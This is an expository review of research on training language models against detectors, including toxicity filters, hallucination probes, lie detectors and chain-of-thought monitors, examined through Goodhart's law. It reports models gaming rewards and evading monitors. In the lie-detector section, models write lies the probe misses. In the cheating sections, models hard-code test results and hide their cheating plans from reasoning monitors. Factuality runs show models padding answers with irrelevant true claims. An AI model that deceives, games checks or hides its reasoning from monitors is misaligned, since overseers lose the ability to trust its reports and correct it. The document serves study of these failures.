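The strictest data filter raised the loss to about that of an unfiltered model a third of the size. The loss rose by 34% on the documents that Perspective scored as most toxic, which is roughly what the filter is meant to do, but it also rose by 7% on the least toxic ones. The increase also varied across groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, and filtering made it worse at predicting those about actresses. Of the ethnic groups in the test, the unfiltered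 model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, and the loss rose most on these sentences. The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English, which the model already predicted poorly, than on tweets in White-Aligned English.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had found a similar pattern a few months earlier. Every method they tried made models much worse at predicting toxic tweets, as intended, and somewhat worse at predicting harmless ones. They attributed part of the second effect to having trained the methods on comments but tested them on tweets.

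Over-suppression comes from a detector's false alarms, while evasion comes from its misses. When Perspective wrongly flags a harmless document about gay people, the data filter deletes it, and the new model has one fewer example of how to write about gay people without abuse. Human toxicity ratings can expose evasion but not over-suppression, because a model that never writes about a group gets excellent ratings.

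Even a suitable check can be too weak. Welbl and colleagues proved this for loss when a developer filters the output. Suppose that the filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε. Filtering then divides that text's probability by at most 1/ε, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

−(1/n) · ln ε

Suppose a badly biased filter discards 99% of all texts that mention an actress, so that ε = 0.01. For a text of 100 tokens, this would raise the loss by at most 0.046, compared with a loss of about 3.4 on such sentences. Readers would notice almost at once that actresses had vanished from the output, even though the loss had barely changed. Welbl and colleagues therefore advise treating a large gap in loss as evidence of bias, but not treating a small gap as evidence that bias is absent.

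Strathern's slogan implies that the measure will get worse, and Perspective did get worse, but the slogan gives no reason to expect that a model would become bad at writing about Hispanic Americans. A researcher who hired human raters because of the slogan would have learned that toxicity had fallen and might not have checked for other problems.

Welbl and colleagues predicted that a model might inherit the errors of toxicity classifiers, because earlier studies had shown that these classifiers flag words such as "gay" and score African-American English as more toxic. They tested this on text about and by the groups concerned. The main text of their paper does not mention Goodhart's law.

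Faal and Schmitt cite both 2021 papers, and they redesigned their reward model in response to the warning about bias. They did not act on the other finding, that Perspective measures toxicity less reliably once a model has been detoxified, although it applied directly to their evaluation. So even knowing a specific result did not lead them to change how they evaluated their model.

### An experiment that set out to test the law

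Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, cite Goodhart's law in their abstract but still train against probes, which are detectors that read a model's activations, to find out whether the probes stop working. They chose toxicity as a convenient first test because it is easy to recognise in text. They have harder applications in mind, above all dishonesty. Around the same time or later, other researchers trained models against lie detectors and hallucination probes.

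Wehner and Fritz used a version of Gemma-3-1B, an open Google model with about a billion parameters, that had no safety training. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from the Civil Comments dataset, and a RoBERTa classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. They fitted each probe to 500 labelled examples, using the model's average activations at one layer.

The training pairs came from five candidate responses to each of 10,000 comments. In one condition, the candidate that the RoBERTa classifier scored as least toxic became the preferred answer, and the one it scored as most toxic became the rejected answer. In the other conditions, the scores came from a single probe or the average of ten probes. Direct preference optimisation then trained a model on each set of pairs.

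They measured how well the probes still worked afterwards by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen toxic response a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A probe that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would stay the same if training lowered every score by the same amount, although a fixed alarm threshold might then miss every toxic response.

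Wehner and Fritz tested the probes used in training along with two other kinds: held-out probes, which they fitted before training but did not use in it, and retrained probes, which they fitted to the model after training. A low AUC for the retrained probes would suggest that the information had become harder to find, not just that the old probes no longer matched how the model represented it.

| Source of preference labels | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
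|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of responses were toxic, and all three conditions lowered that rate. The probes detected toxicity better after training against probes than after training against the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz describe this as unexpected. Anyone who applied Goodhart's law directly would have predicted that the detector used as a target would degrade most.

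They suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features that the probes read, because it has to tell preferred from rejected responses. The features may instead have survived simply because the probes chose the pairs before training began, and nothing the model wrote afterwards received a score. Training therefore could not reward the model for producing an activation pattern that fools the probe, as reinforcement learning could.

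Their second experiment fits this explanation. They trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's score to the training loss, so each update could change the activations to lower that score. The training probe's AUC was slightly lower with the penalty (0.942) than without it (0.974), while retrained probes reached 0.973. The model seems to have slightly evaded that particular probe without hiding the information. The penalty also reduced toxicity only a little, from 38% of responses to 35%.

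Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that all these numbers are fragile. They ran each condition with one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between the classifier and the probes is three or four responses.

### One classifier in three roles

The experiment had a good check on whether the model evaded the probes, but no independent measure of toxicity. Wehner and Fritz used the same RoBERTa classifier to label the data for the probes, choose the training pairs in the baseline condition and count the toxic responses at the end. They apparently also used it to determine which responses were toxic when they computed the AUCs. According to Hanu, whose group built the classifier, it is likely to flag any comment containing swear words, whatever the writer's intention. It was also trained on Civil Comments, the source of the prompts.

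Evasion of this classifier could therefore explain part of the result. Wehner and Fritz did not test this, so the following argument is inferred from their design. In the baseline condition, training favoured any response the classifier scored as harmless, including toxic ones it missed. If those became more common, the true toxicity rate would be above 11%. The probes might still correctly classify these responses as toxic, but this would be counted as an error because the classifier had labelled them harmless. Some of the fall to 0.770 would then come from wrong labels rather than changes in the activations.

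A rough calculation limits how much evasion can explain. Suppose a perfect probe ranks every truly toxic response above every harmless one and orders responses at random within each group. If a share f of the responses that the classifier leaves unflagged are toxic, the probe's measured AUC is 1 − f/2. For the AUC to fall to 0.770, 46% of the unflagged responses would have to be toxic, which is hard to believe because it would mean that training had made the model far more toxic than before.

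False alarms are a simpler explanation. If a share g of the flagged responses are harmless, the AUC falls to 1 − g/2 by the same reasoning. Only 11 responses in 100 were still flagged, so five harmless ones among them would be enough to explain the drop. Welbl and colleagues had found false alarms of this kind remaining after strong interventions. On this explanation, the classifier's remaining flags had become unreliable, and the probes were correct where they differed from them.

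The training probes had AUCs of 0.977 and 0.987, which counts against both explanations, because training against probes should also have left behind the toxic responses that the probes miss and so lowered their AUC. Perhaps selection was too weak to lower it, or perhaps classifier training did change the activations, as Wehner and Fritz believe. With about a dozen toxic responses in each condition, chance may also have contributed. People could label all 300 test responses in an afternoon, without seeing the scores, and their labels would show how many of the classifier's flags were false and how many toxic responses it missed.

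## Hallucination detectors used as rewards

People take longer to check a response for hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact, than for toxicity, because they usually have to look something up. Reinforcement learning can require millions of these checks, so developers have trained models against detectors, which are faster.

### Probes that grade corrections

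In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, used rewards from probes to train a model to correct its own hallucinations. The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

To build the probes, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma write long, fact-filled answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, extracted about 65 checkable claims from each answer and looked them up on the web. It labelled 65% of the roughly 5 million claims as supported and 23% as unsupported, and could not classify the rest. Gemma then tried to correct or withdraw the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. The researchers fitted four probes to predict Gemini's labels and grades from Gemma's activations.

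A round of training works as follows:

1. The model answers a question.
2. One probe locates the claims in the answer, and a second estimates the probability that each is a hallucination. Claims that score 0.7 or more are flagged.
3. The model sees a flagged claim in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short passage doing so. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
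4. A third probe grades corrections and a fourth grades retractions, each by estimating the probability that the passage succeeds. This estimate becomes the reward, provided that the original model, acting as a judge, finds the passage readable and specific.
5. The algorithm makes the passages with above-average rewards more likely.

Prasad and colleagues expected retracting to be easier for the model than correcting, since a retraction doesn't require the right answer. They therefore capped the reward for a retraction at 0.65 and adjusted it during training to keep retractions near 40%. Of the hallucinations the probes caught, the model properly retracted 50% and corrected under 3% after 60 steps. After 360 steps, the figures were 36% and 17%.

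The rewards apply only to the corrections and retractions, so the training doesn't directly reward the model for making fewer false claims in its original answer.

### What makes up the 58%

For their main result, Prasad and colleagues kept the probes running after training. Whenever the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible responses to it. The system takes the most common action among them, inserts the highest-scoring passage for that action into the answer, and lets the model continue from there. On 999 held-out questions, this reduced hallucinations by 58%. Averages over three random seeds show where the reduction comes from:

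| Set-up | Hallucinations per answer | Part of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points (policy) |
| Trained model with corrections inserted | 9.6 | 35 points (in-context) |
| The same, not counting hallucinations it corrected or retracted | 7.4 | 13 points (direct) |

Only the first 10 points reflect a change in what the model writes unaided. The 35 points arise because the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of an answer once a correction appears. The web article accompanying the paper, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, suggests that an early correction prevents later claims from building on the error and may also make the model more careful.

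The reduction is 31% when the corrections are stored separately and not inserted. The original model achieves about the same reduction without reinforcement learning when its corrections are inserted as it writes. The probes and insertion alone can therefore produce roughly half of the headline result.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064, about 90 times as much, counting only the search fees. Goodfire gives a lower figure for its own method, about $2,500 for some 360 steps. The $3,818 leaves out the labels needed to build the probes. At the same price per request, labelling the claims and grading the corrections would have cost very roughly $60,000. Including that makes the saving on a single run closer to fivefold, though later runs could reuse the probes.

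### What the frozen copy prevents

Researchers disagree about whether anyone should train against probes at all, partly because a probe becomes useless for monitoring once a model learns to evade it. Prasad and colleagues identified this risk and, to avoid it, ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training.

If the probes read the activations of the model being trained, the model could evade them by changing its activations without changing its text. If the finished text instead goes through a frozen copy of the original model, and the probes read the copy's activations, the same text always gets the same score however the trained model changes. Training therefore can't reward this kind of evasion.

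The model can still earn a higher reward by writing text that the probe misjudges. If a wrong correction produces the same activations in the frozen copy as a right one, it will score well every time because the detector doesn't change, and training will reinforce it.

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) deliberately exploited this weakness. They wanted difficult examples for training a better hallucination detector, so they froze the current detector and rewarded a second model, the generator, for hallucinations that the detector often missed. The generator learned to write true answers instead, which was easier and still earned the reward because the detector correctly found nothing wrong with them. Yang and colleagues then required each answer either to omit the known correct answer or to name something absent from the source document. The generator then produced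 trivial answers and refusals, which they also penalised.

Without the requirement, the average reward reached the maximum of 1.0, but none of the ten answers checked by hand contained a hallucination. With all the safeguards, nine out of ten did. These samples were small, but they were enough to show a complete failure that was not visible in the reward.

Prasad and colleagues tested for both kinds of evasion. To look for changed activations, they ran the reward probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy and used them to pick the best of 32 passages. The chosen passages succeeded about 55% of the time with either model. The probes that flag claims also still worked on the trained model, catching 61% of its hallucinations, compared with 62% of the original model's.

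Goodfire concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't support that comparison, because the probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, so changing representations earned no reward. Testing it would require running the probes on the model being trained. The result does show that 360 steps of this training did not spoil the probes by accident, which matters to anyone who wants to keep using them as monitors.

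If the model had mainly been learning to write text that the probes misjudged, its reward would have risen without a matching improvement in Gemini's grades. Instead, the share of caught hallucinations that Gemini graded as properly corrected or retracted rose from 17% to 52% over training. Selecting the original model's passages by probe score also raised the Gemini-graded success rate, from 17% for a single passage to 34% for the best of 256. There was no sign of the downturn that Gao and colleagues saw when they optimised hard against a reward model, though Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might change this.

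The same evaluation showed that in an earlier version of the project, the model hallucinated more after training. The reward in that version came from Gemma's written verdicts on its own corrections, and Prasad and colleagues blame the poor quality of those verdicts. They considered the experiment too expensive to repeat with the final method, so they did not directly compare the two kinds of reward.

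### Gemini on both sides

Gemini 2.5 Pro also counted the hallucinations in the final evaluation, using the same prompts and tools that produced the probes' training labels. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of the labels are therefore "internally consistent by construction". Gemini's count can show where the probes differ from Gemini, but it isn't an independent measure, because the probes learned from Gemini's labels.

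Suppose that many websites repeat a false story about a historical figure and Gemini accepts it as true. The probes will tend to accept it too, training may reinforce it, and the final error count will omit it. Running the evaluation on more answers would not reveal the error.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this point. It compares two cases with the same automatic checker. In one, every answer the checker accepts is correct, and in the other, some accepted answers are wrong. Training uses only the checker's scores, so with the same random choices it runs identically in both cases and produces the same record. An alarm based on that record therefore cannot go off only in the case with wrong answers.

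Over the course of the project, Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 randomly chosen labels and grades by repeating the web searches themselves, but they don't give an error rate. The checks covered the labelling method throughout its development, so they are better evidence that Gemini was generally reliable than that it was equally reliable before and after training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes experiments in which a checker model marked answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria, and its marks became the reward. A separate panel of judges also scored the answers for reference. When GPT-4o-mini was the checker, its scores rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. In the medical runs, the rate at which the checker gave credit that the panel rejected began near 39% and climbed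 by about 25 percentage points. The model being trained evaded the checker through the text of its answers alone, and a stronger checker reduced this evasion but didn't eliminate it. The criteria cover more than factual accuracy, so the percentages don't carry over to hallucination probes.

### Fewer hallucinations, or less information?

A model can also reduce its hallucinations by saying less. Prasad and colleagues checked for this and found that the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers on completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time, which is not a clear difference.

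These checks make a large loss of content unlikely, but they could miss a shift towards vaguer claims, since a precise date and an approximate one may each count as one claim. They could also miss a shift towards claims that Gemini can't classify, which made up 12% of the claims in the original data and don't count as hallucinations. If the model replaced some false claims with these, the hallucination count would fall while the total stayed the same. The main results give only the total and the number of hallucinations, so they don't rule this out.

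With corrections inserted, the number of claims drops to 59.1, about four fewer than the trained model makes on its own, and hallucinations drop by about six. The missing claims would account for only about one of those six if they were no more likely to be wrong than average, but for most of the six if the model would have got them all wrong. A reader might be happy with the second outcome, though it would mean the model had become more selective and not much better informed.

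The method suppresses some true claims. Before training, the model kept about 37% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. After training, it kept almost none and "corrected" or retracted the rest. The reward design encouraged this because only corrections and retractions could earn a positive reward. About one true claim is lost per answer, and the 58% figure already includes each of these losses as a new error.

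In about 3% of answers with inserted corrections, a mistaken correction near the beginning disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, when asked about the American legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model began to discuss it, then wrote that it knew of no such case and kept retracting its account.

### True but beside the point

A fact-checker that checks only whether claims are true also accepts true claims that don't answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran into this problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) when they trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an automatic fact-checker, VeriScore, as the reward. VeriScore splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence, and uses a language model to check whether the evidence supports each claim.

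In an early experiment, the researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, which made the answer excellent by VeriScore's standards.

Chen and colleagues then compared several rewards on six sets of questions. Precision is the percentage of claims that VeriScore rated as supported. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

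| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The run with the highest precision produced the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. Chen and colleagues found that the model had padded these answers with correct general statements that had little to do with the question. Unsupported claims more than halved, so this was not strictly evasion, but the model achieved part of that reduction by changing the subject, which VeriScore could not detect.

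Chen and colleagues also warn that rewarding precision makes answers shorter, since a single safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. In the table, however, the number of supported claims rises under every reward. It fell from 23.5 to 17.5 in an earlier stage of training, when the model imitated the most precise of ten sample answers to each question. The difference may be due to the reward formula, which divides the number of supported claims by the total number plus one, so an answer with one correct claim scores 0.5 and an answer with fifty scores 0.98. They added the one to avoid dividing by zero, but it also removes most of the incentive to give a single safe fact.

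To discourage irrelevant answers, they added a small bonus whenever a judge model preferred the new answer to the original model's. Compared with rewarding precision alone, this lowered precision by less than two points and raised the share of answers GPT-4o preferred to the original model's from 43.5% to 54.4%. The judge is another detector that training could exploit. To guard against this, they used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge in training and kept GPT-4o for the evaluation, so the gain appeared with a judge that had played no part in the reward. The padding returned when they gave more weight to detail.

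The evidence on factual accuracy is weaker. Chen and colleagues used different models to run VeriScore in training and in evaluation, but both versions extract claims, search for evidence and judge the claims in the same way, so they could make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues left out human checks because of the cost, which an earlier study had put at about $4 per answer. They list the lack of human checks as a limitation and warn that training may have adapted the model to VeriScore's quirks.

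Relevance can also suffer when the check is simple and nearly objective. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Goyal rewarded a Llama model for citing references that exist. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases, and the penalty for an invented reference was twice the reward for a real one. On 40 medical questions, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%.

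Goyal then checked the gain for signs of gaming and found none on the points tested. The model was not reusing the same references across questions, repeating them within an answer, or crowding them into single sentences. After training, answers with positive rewards cited about as many references as the others, whereas before training the few answers with positive rewards had earned them by citing very little. However, the program that supplied the reward also measured the result.

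The share of references with a DOI, the code that links directly to a publication, fell from 54% to 14%. This change is harder to interpret. Goyal sees it as caution, because the model had often invented DOIs, but it also leaves readers with fewer direct links to follow.

Goyal found a clearer problem by reading the answers to the question whose score had dropped most, which was about cannabidiol's effect on liver enzymes. The original model had cited a study on that subject, but the trained model cited better-known work on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. None of the six audit checks measured relevance, so the same problem could have gone unnoticed on the 30 questions where the score improved.

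## When training against lie detectors and reasoning monitors produced honesty, and when evasion

Lie detectors, many of which are probes, are meant to detect when a model contradicts information it has, not when it hallucinates and gets a fact wrong. Several groups have trained models against these detectors, and against monitors for cheating on programming tasks, to find out when a model becomes honest and when it learns to avoid detection.

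Awareness of the problem apparently restrained some developers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, note that developers typically keep lie detectors out of training because they fear contaminating the detectors and teaching models to game them. Inconvenience may have restrained others. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, describes a common belief among AI safety researchers that nobody should train on a model's internals, but he also thinks that adding such training to the leading companies' systems would be a "massive pain". A commenter replied that it would take a few days at most.

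Cundy and Gleave thought it was generally unwise to optimise against a monitor, but that developers would likely do something similar to save on labelling, so they tested what would happen.

### A lie detector in the labelling step

People who label answers for preference training may prefer a lie if they don't notice it. Experts with time to check would notice, but they are expensive. A developer could therefore run a lie detector over all the answers and send only the flagged ones to an expert.

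To simulate this, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each has background information, a question about it, and two answers, one truthful and one that the background directly contradicts. In one example, a faulty filter has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

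Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for 5% of the data, then let it influence the labels on the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie that the probe detected scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. When choosing between a missed lie and a truthful answer, the simulated labeller chose the lie about 73% of the time. They acknowledge that the best policy under these rules is to lie without being detected.

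They then trained models in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model on the existing pairs. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, sampled eight answers to each question from the model and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The scores came from a reward model trained on the labels. The probe affected only the labels, so, as with Prasad and colleagues' frozen copy, a model could evade it only by changing what it wrote.

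GPT-4o counted the lies afterwards, and its verdicts matched human ones 91% of the time. It gave these results for three of the trained models:

| Training method | Share of lies the probe catches | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time. With GRPO, the rate jumped above 85% once the probe caught fewer than roughly 70% of lies, and the probe used in training missed nearly all of these models' lies. With DPO, the rate stayed under 25% for any realistic probe. GPT-4o's errors are large enough to make 8% hard to distinguish from 15%, but not from 93%.

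The models that lied had learned something specific about the probe. Suppose it catches a share t of all lies and the model can't tell which ones. A lie then earns, on average,

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer earns 1 point, so lying earns more on average only when t is below one third. At a t of 57%, a lie chosen without regard to the probe would earn about 0.3 points on average, less than a truthful answer. The GRPO model lied anyway, so it must have learned to write the kinds of lies that the probe missed.

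### Exploration, accuracy and the KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between the two methods to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to each question and trains the model on their scores. DPO uses only one pair of answers per question, so the model has little chance to learn what distinguishes undetected lies from detected ones. It mostly learned how often the labels favoured lies overall. Wehner and Fritz also used DPO on answers scored in advance, and their toxicity probes still worked afterwards.

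The strength of the reward model also affected the result. When Cundy and Gleave trained a stronger one directly on the point values, GRPO needed a probe that caught about 75% of lies to produce honest models, up from about 60% with the ordinary reward model in the same comparison. The stronger reward model reproduced the labels more accurately, including the probe's mistakes, so the accuracy developers normally want made honesty harder to produce.

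With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, the outcome depended on the strength of the KL penalty. When its coefficient β was below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies, and as β rose the rate fell towards zero. At the lowest setting, 0.001, every answer followed the same stock template. With a probe that caught about 91%, β made much less difference. A strong KL penalty also helped in the fabrication example when the bad behaviour was itself rewarded. However, it favours honesty only if the starting model is mostly honest.

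Making a probe more sensitive produces more false alarms. When set to catch over 99% of lies, this one flagged more than 10% of truthful answers. In the main experiment, an expert checked every flagged answer, so the false alarms only cost money. Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper scheme that treated every flagged answer as a lie, which would save 48,600 expert labels in a typical case. This worked about as well as expert checking when the probe caught 80% to 90% of lies, but in preliminary runs lying increased again when the probe caught more than 90%. They suspect that the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the probe.

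They advise using a detector that catches over 90% of lies, a training method with little exploration, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a separate monitor to check for evasion. They doubt that all of this will carry over to the largest models. Probes got slightly better as models got larger, but a larger reward model may learn a detector's gaps from fewer examples, and developers of reasoning models tend to use weak KL penalties.

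### Cheating that arises by itself

Cundy and Gleave rewarded undetected lies directly, which no developer would do on purpose. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), published by FAR.AI, the organisation where both of them work, describes a more realistic experiment. A model earns rewards for programs that pass a set of tests, and it discovers that it can hard-code the expected results without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking. The researchers added a penalty from a probe for deception and found three outcomes:

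- **Honesty.** The model solves the problem or fails openly.
- **Changed activations.** The model still cheats and presents the result as genuine, but its activations no longer trigger the probe.
- **Changed text.** The model cheats and writes something that the probe doesn't flag, typically with a justification for the cheat.

The activations changed during reinforcement learning whether or not the researchers applied the penalty. The penalty encouraged only the changes in text. The researchers argue that theory predicts this for policy-gradient methods such as GRPO.

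A short calculation shows why that is plausible. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, π(y) for the probability that it writes text y, and r(y) for the reward. Because the probe reads the activations of the model in training, r depends on θ as well. The average reward then changes with θ in two ways:

∇E[r] = E[r(y) · ∇ log π(y)] + E[∇r(y)]

The first term makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second changes the activations so that the same text scores better. A policy-gradient algorithm treats each reward as a fixed number and computes only the first term, so it doesn't directly train the activations to evade the probe. Wehner and Fritz's second experiment did, because its training loss included the probe's score.

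Strong KL regularisation combined with a large detector penalty produced honest models. The abstract on FAR.AI's website says these settings "can yield" honesty, which is more cautious than "reliably yield" in the ICML abstract. Both abstracts present probes as a workable training signal for tasks that invite reward hacking, a view very different from the usual reading of Goodhart's law.

### Penalties on written reasoning

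Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during reinforcement learning whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After a small amount of this training, the model cheated less and became more capable, but after more of it, the model continued to cheat and its reasoning no longer revealed the plan. Cundy and Gleave point out that Baker and colleagues used the true record of cheating only for evaluation, which gave them an independent measure.

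The model could avoid this penalty by not cheating or by leaving the cheat out of its reasoning. If it stopped cheating, it could lose the reward for passing the tests, whereas leaving the cheat out of its reasoning didn't reduce its reward.

Keeping the monitor away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning revealing. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites work by Drori and colleagues which found that penalising only the final output can also make the reasoning less revealing.

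Some of the damage may be reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models whose written reasoning had become less informative and trained them further to strengthen the statistical link between the reasoning and the answer. This recovered most or all of the monitor's lost performance. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning was intact to begin with.

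### Why an accurate monitor can fail

Wong and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of penalties. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on programming exercises with a loophole that let it replace the tests with its own. The model did not write out any reasoning. They repeated every experiment ten times with the training data in different orders, because results vary a lot between runs.

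In a smaller benchmark in the same programming environment, with three runs per setting, no run with a probe penalty ended in widespread cheating. Even an inaccurate language-model judge gave some protection, though some runs appeared to exploit their monitor. In the ten-run version, most runs with a basic probe or judge penalty ended in cheating. A difference in the probes' training data may explain much of the contrast, since the earlier probe learned from examples of this particular loophole and the later one from other data.

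The monitors had been accurate before training. Wong and colleagues compared them with artificial monitors that gave the correct verdict except for random errors 10% or 30% of the time. The artificial monitors did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. An accuracy test doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

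Training against one detector can also make held-out detectors less accurate. In three runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who checked the result with one of those three would have missed much of the cheating. More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all of the judges had performed about equally well on the test before training.

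When the penalty was light, the model learned to cheat despite it and had no need to evade the monitor. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating better, but under the heaviest, which was proportional to the monitor's score, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Wong and colleagues disagree with *The Obfuscation Atlas* about activations. They ran the probe over the same text twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's, and measured the difference in score. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first wrote cheating solutions that the probe missed, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become common. They conclude that an ordinary penalty is enough to cause the shift. Heavier penalties correlated only weakly with larger shifts (0.24), and the activations did not shift when flagged solutions were simply dropped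 from training. The calculation above rules out only a direct push on the activations, so the penalty could still shift them indirectly. Either way, the shift came after the cheating, so it can't explain how the cheating began.

A probe fitted to examples of the loophole suppressed cheating in every run that had supplied those examples, and largely suppressed it in new runs. In the new runs, the model's activations still shifted away from the probe, which made the probe a worse monitor even though the model behaved well. A failing probe therefore isn't proof of misbehaviour.

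Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success in *HACKTRACE* with GRPO and a model twice the size, Qwen3-8B. Strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model continued to produce honest, correct solutions, and the probe, which read the model's activations, remained accurate as training changed the model. Hidden tests, which the probe had no access to, provided part of the evidence about which solutions were genuine.

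Two features of their probe may account for this. They trained it on a very large set of the same model's attempts at the same kind of task, which fits Wong and colleagues' result for probes fitted to the loophole. Jiang and colleagues also labelled every attempt to cheat, including those that failed. When they trained monitors only on successful cheats, some ranked attempted cheats as less suspicious than honest work. A penalty based on such a monitor would discourage failed attempts much less, even though a model may learn from them how to cheat successfully.

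Wong and colleagues found that changing the task also helped. With no monitor, every run on the hardest set of problems ended in cheating, but only 60% did on an easier set, where honest attempts earned rewards more often. They then combined easier problems with a more sensitive monitor, either a stronger judge or a probe that removed solutions from training instead of penalising them. In a medical chat task, where the model had learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses, both combinations reduced this to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. In a biography task, the improved judge cut the hallucination rate by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had detected 68% of the hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run.

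### What a careful reader could have predicted

Strathern's slogan held for the weak probes in Cundy and Gleave's experiment but not for the probe that Jiang and colleagues used. A careful reader of Goodhart's version would also ask what the model could gain by evading the detector. In DolusChat, an undetected lie earns twice as much as the truth, so even before any training that reader could have expected more lying with a less sensitive probe, more exploration or a weaker KL penalty. Baker and colleagues' result was predictable in the same way, since the model lost less reward by hiding a plan than by giving it up.

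No one could have used Goodhart's law to predict that the jump in lying would come near 70%, or that DPO and GRPO would differ as much as they did. Cundy and Gleave remark that the two methods don't usually differ so much.

Goodhart's law does not explain some other results. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that activations changed even when the probe was not a training target. A researcher who trained against a probe and then saw it fail would probably blame Goodhart's law, but only a comparison run without the probe penalty could show whether that was right.

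Knowing Goodhart's law did not settle these questions for specialists. In February 2026, Nanda wrote that he did not know, among other things, how much harder it is for a model to defeat a probe used only as a reward than one included in the training loss. He thought the reward version was less worrying, but a commenter guessed that it would be worse because the evasion might carry over to other probes.

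| Experiment | Condition | Outcome | Predictable from the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Probe catches 95% of lies | Mostly honest (8% lies) | Direction, but not the threshold |
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Probe catches 57% of lies | Evasion (93% lies) | Yes, given the rewards |
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Probe catches about 68%, KL penalty varied | Near-honesty if strong, about 90% undetected lies if weak | Direction only |
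| Cundy and Gleave, DPO | Probe catches 82% of lies | Mostly honest (15% lies) | Direction, but not the size of the gap |
| *The Obfuscation Atlas* | Strong KL and detector penalties | Honesty | Direction only |
| *The Obfuscation Atlas* | With or without a detector penalty | Activations drift | No |
| Baker and colleagues | Prolonged penalty on written reasoning | Cheating continues, reasoning hides it | Yes |
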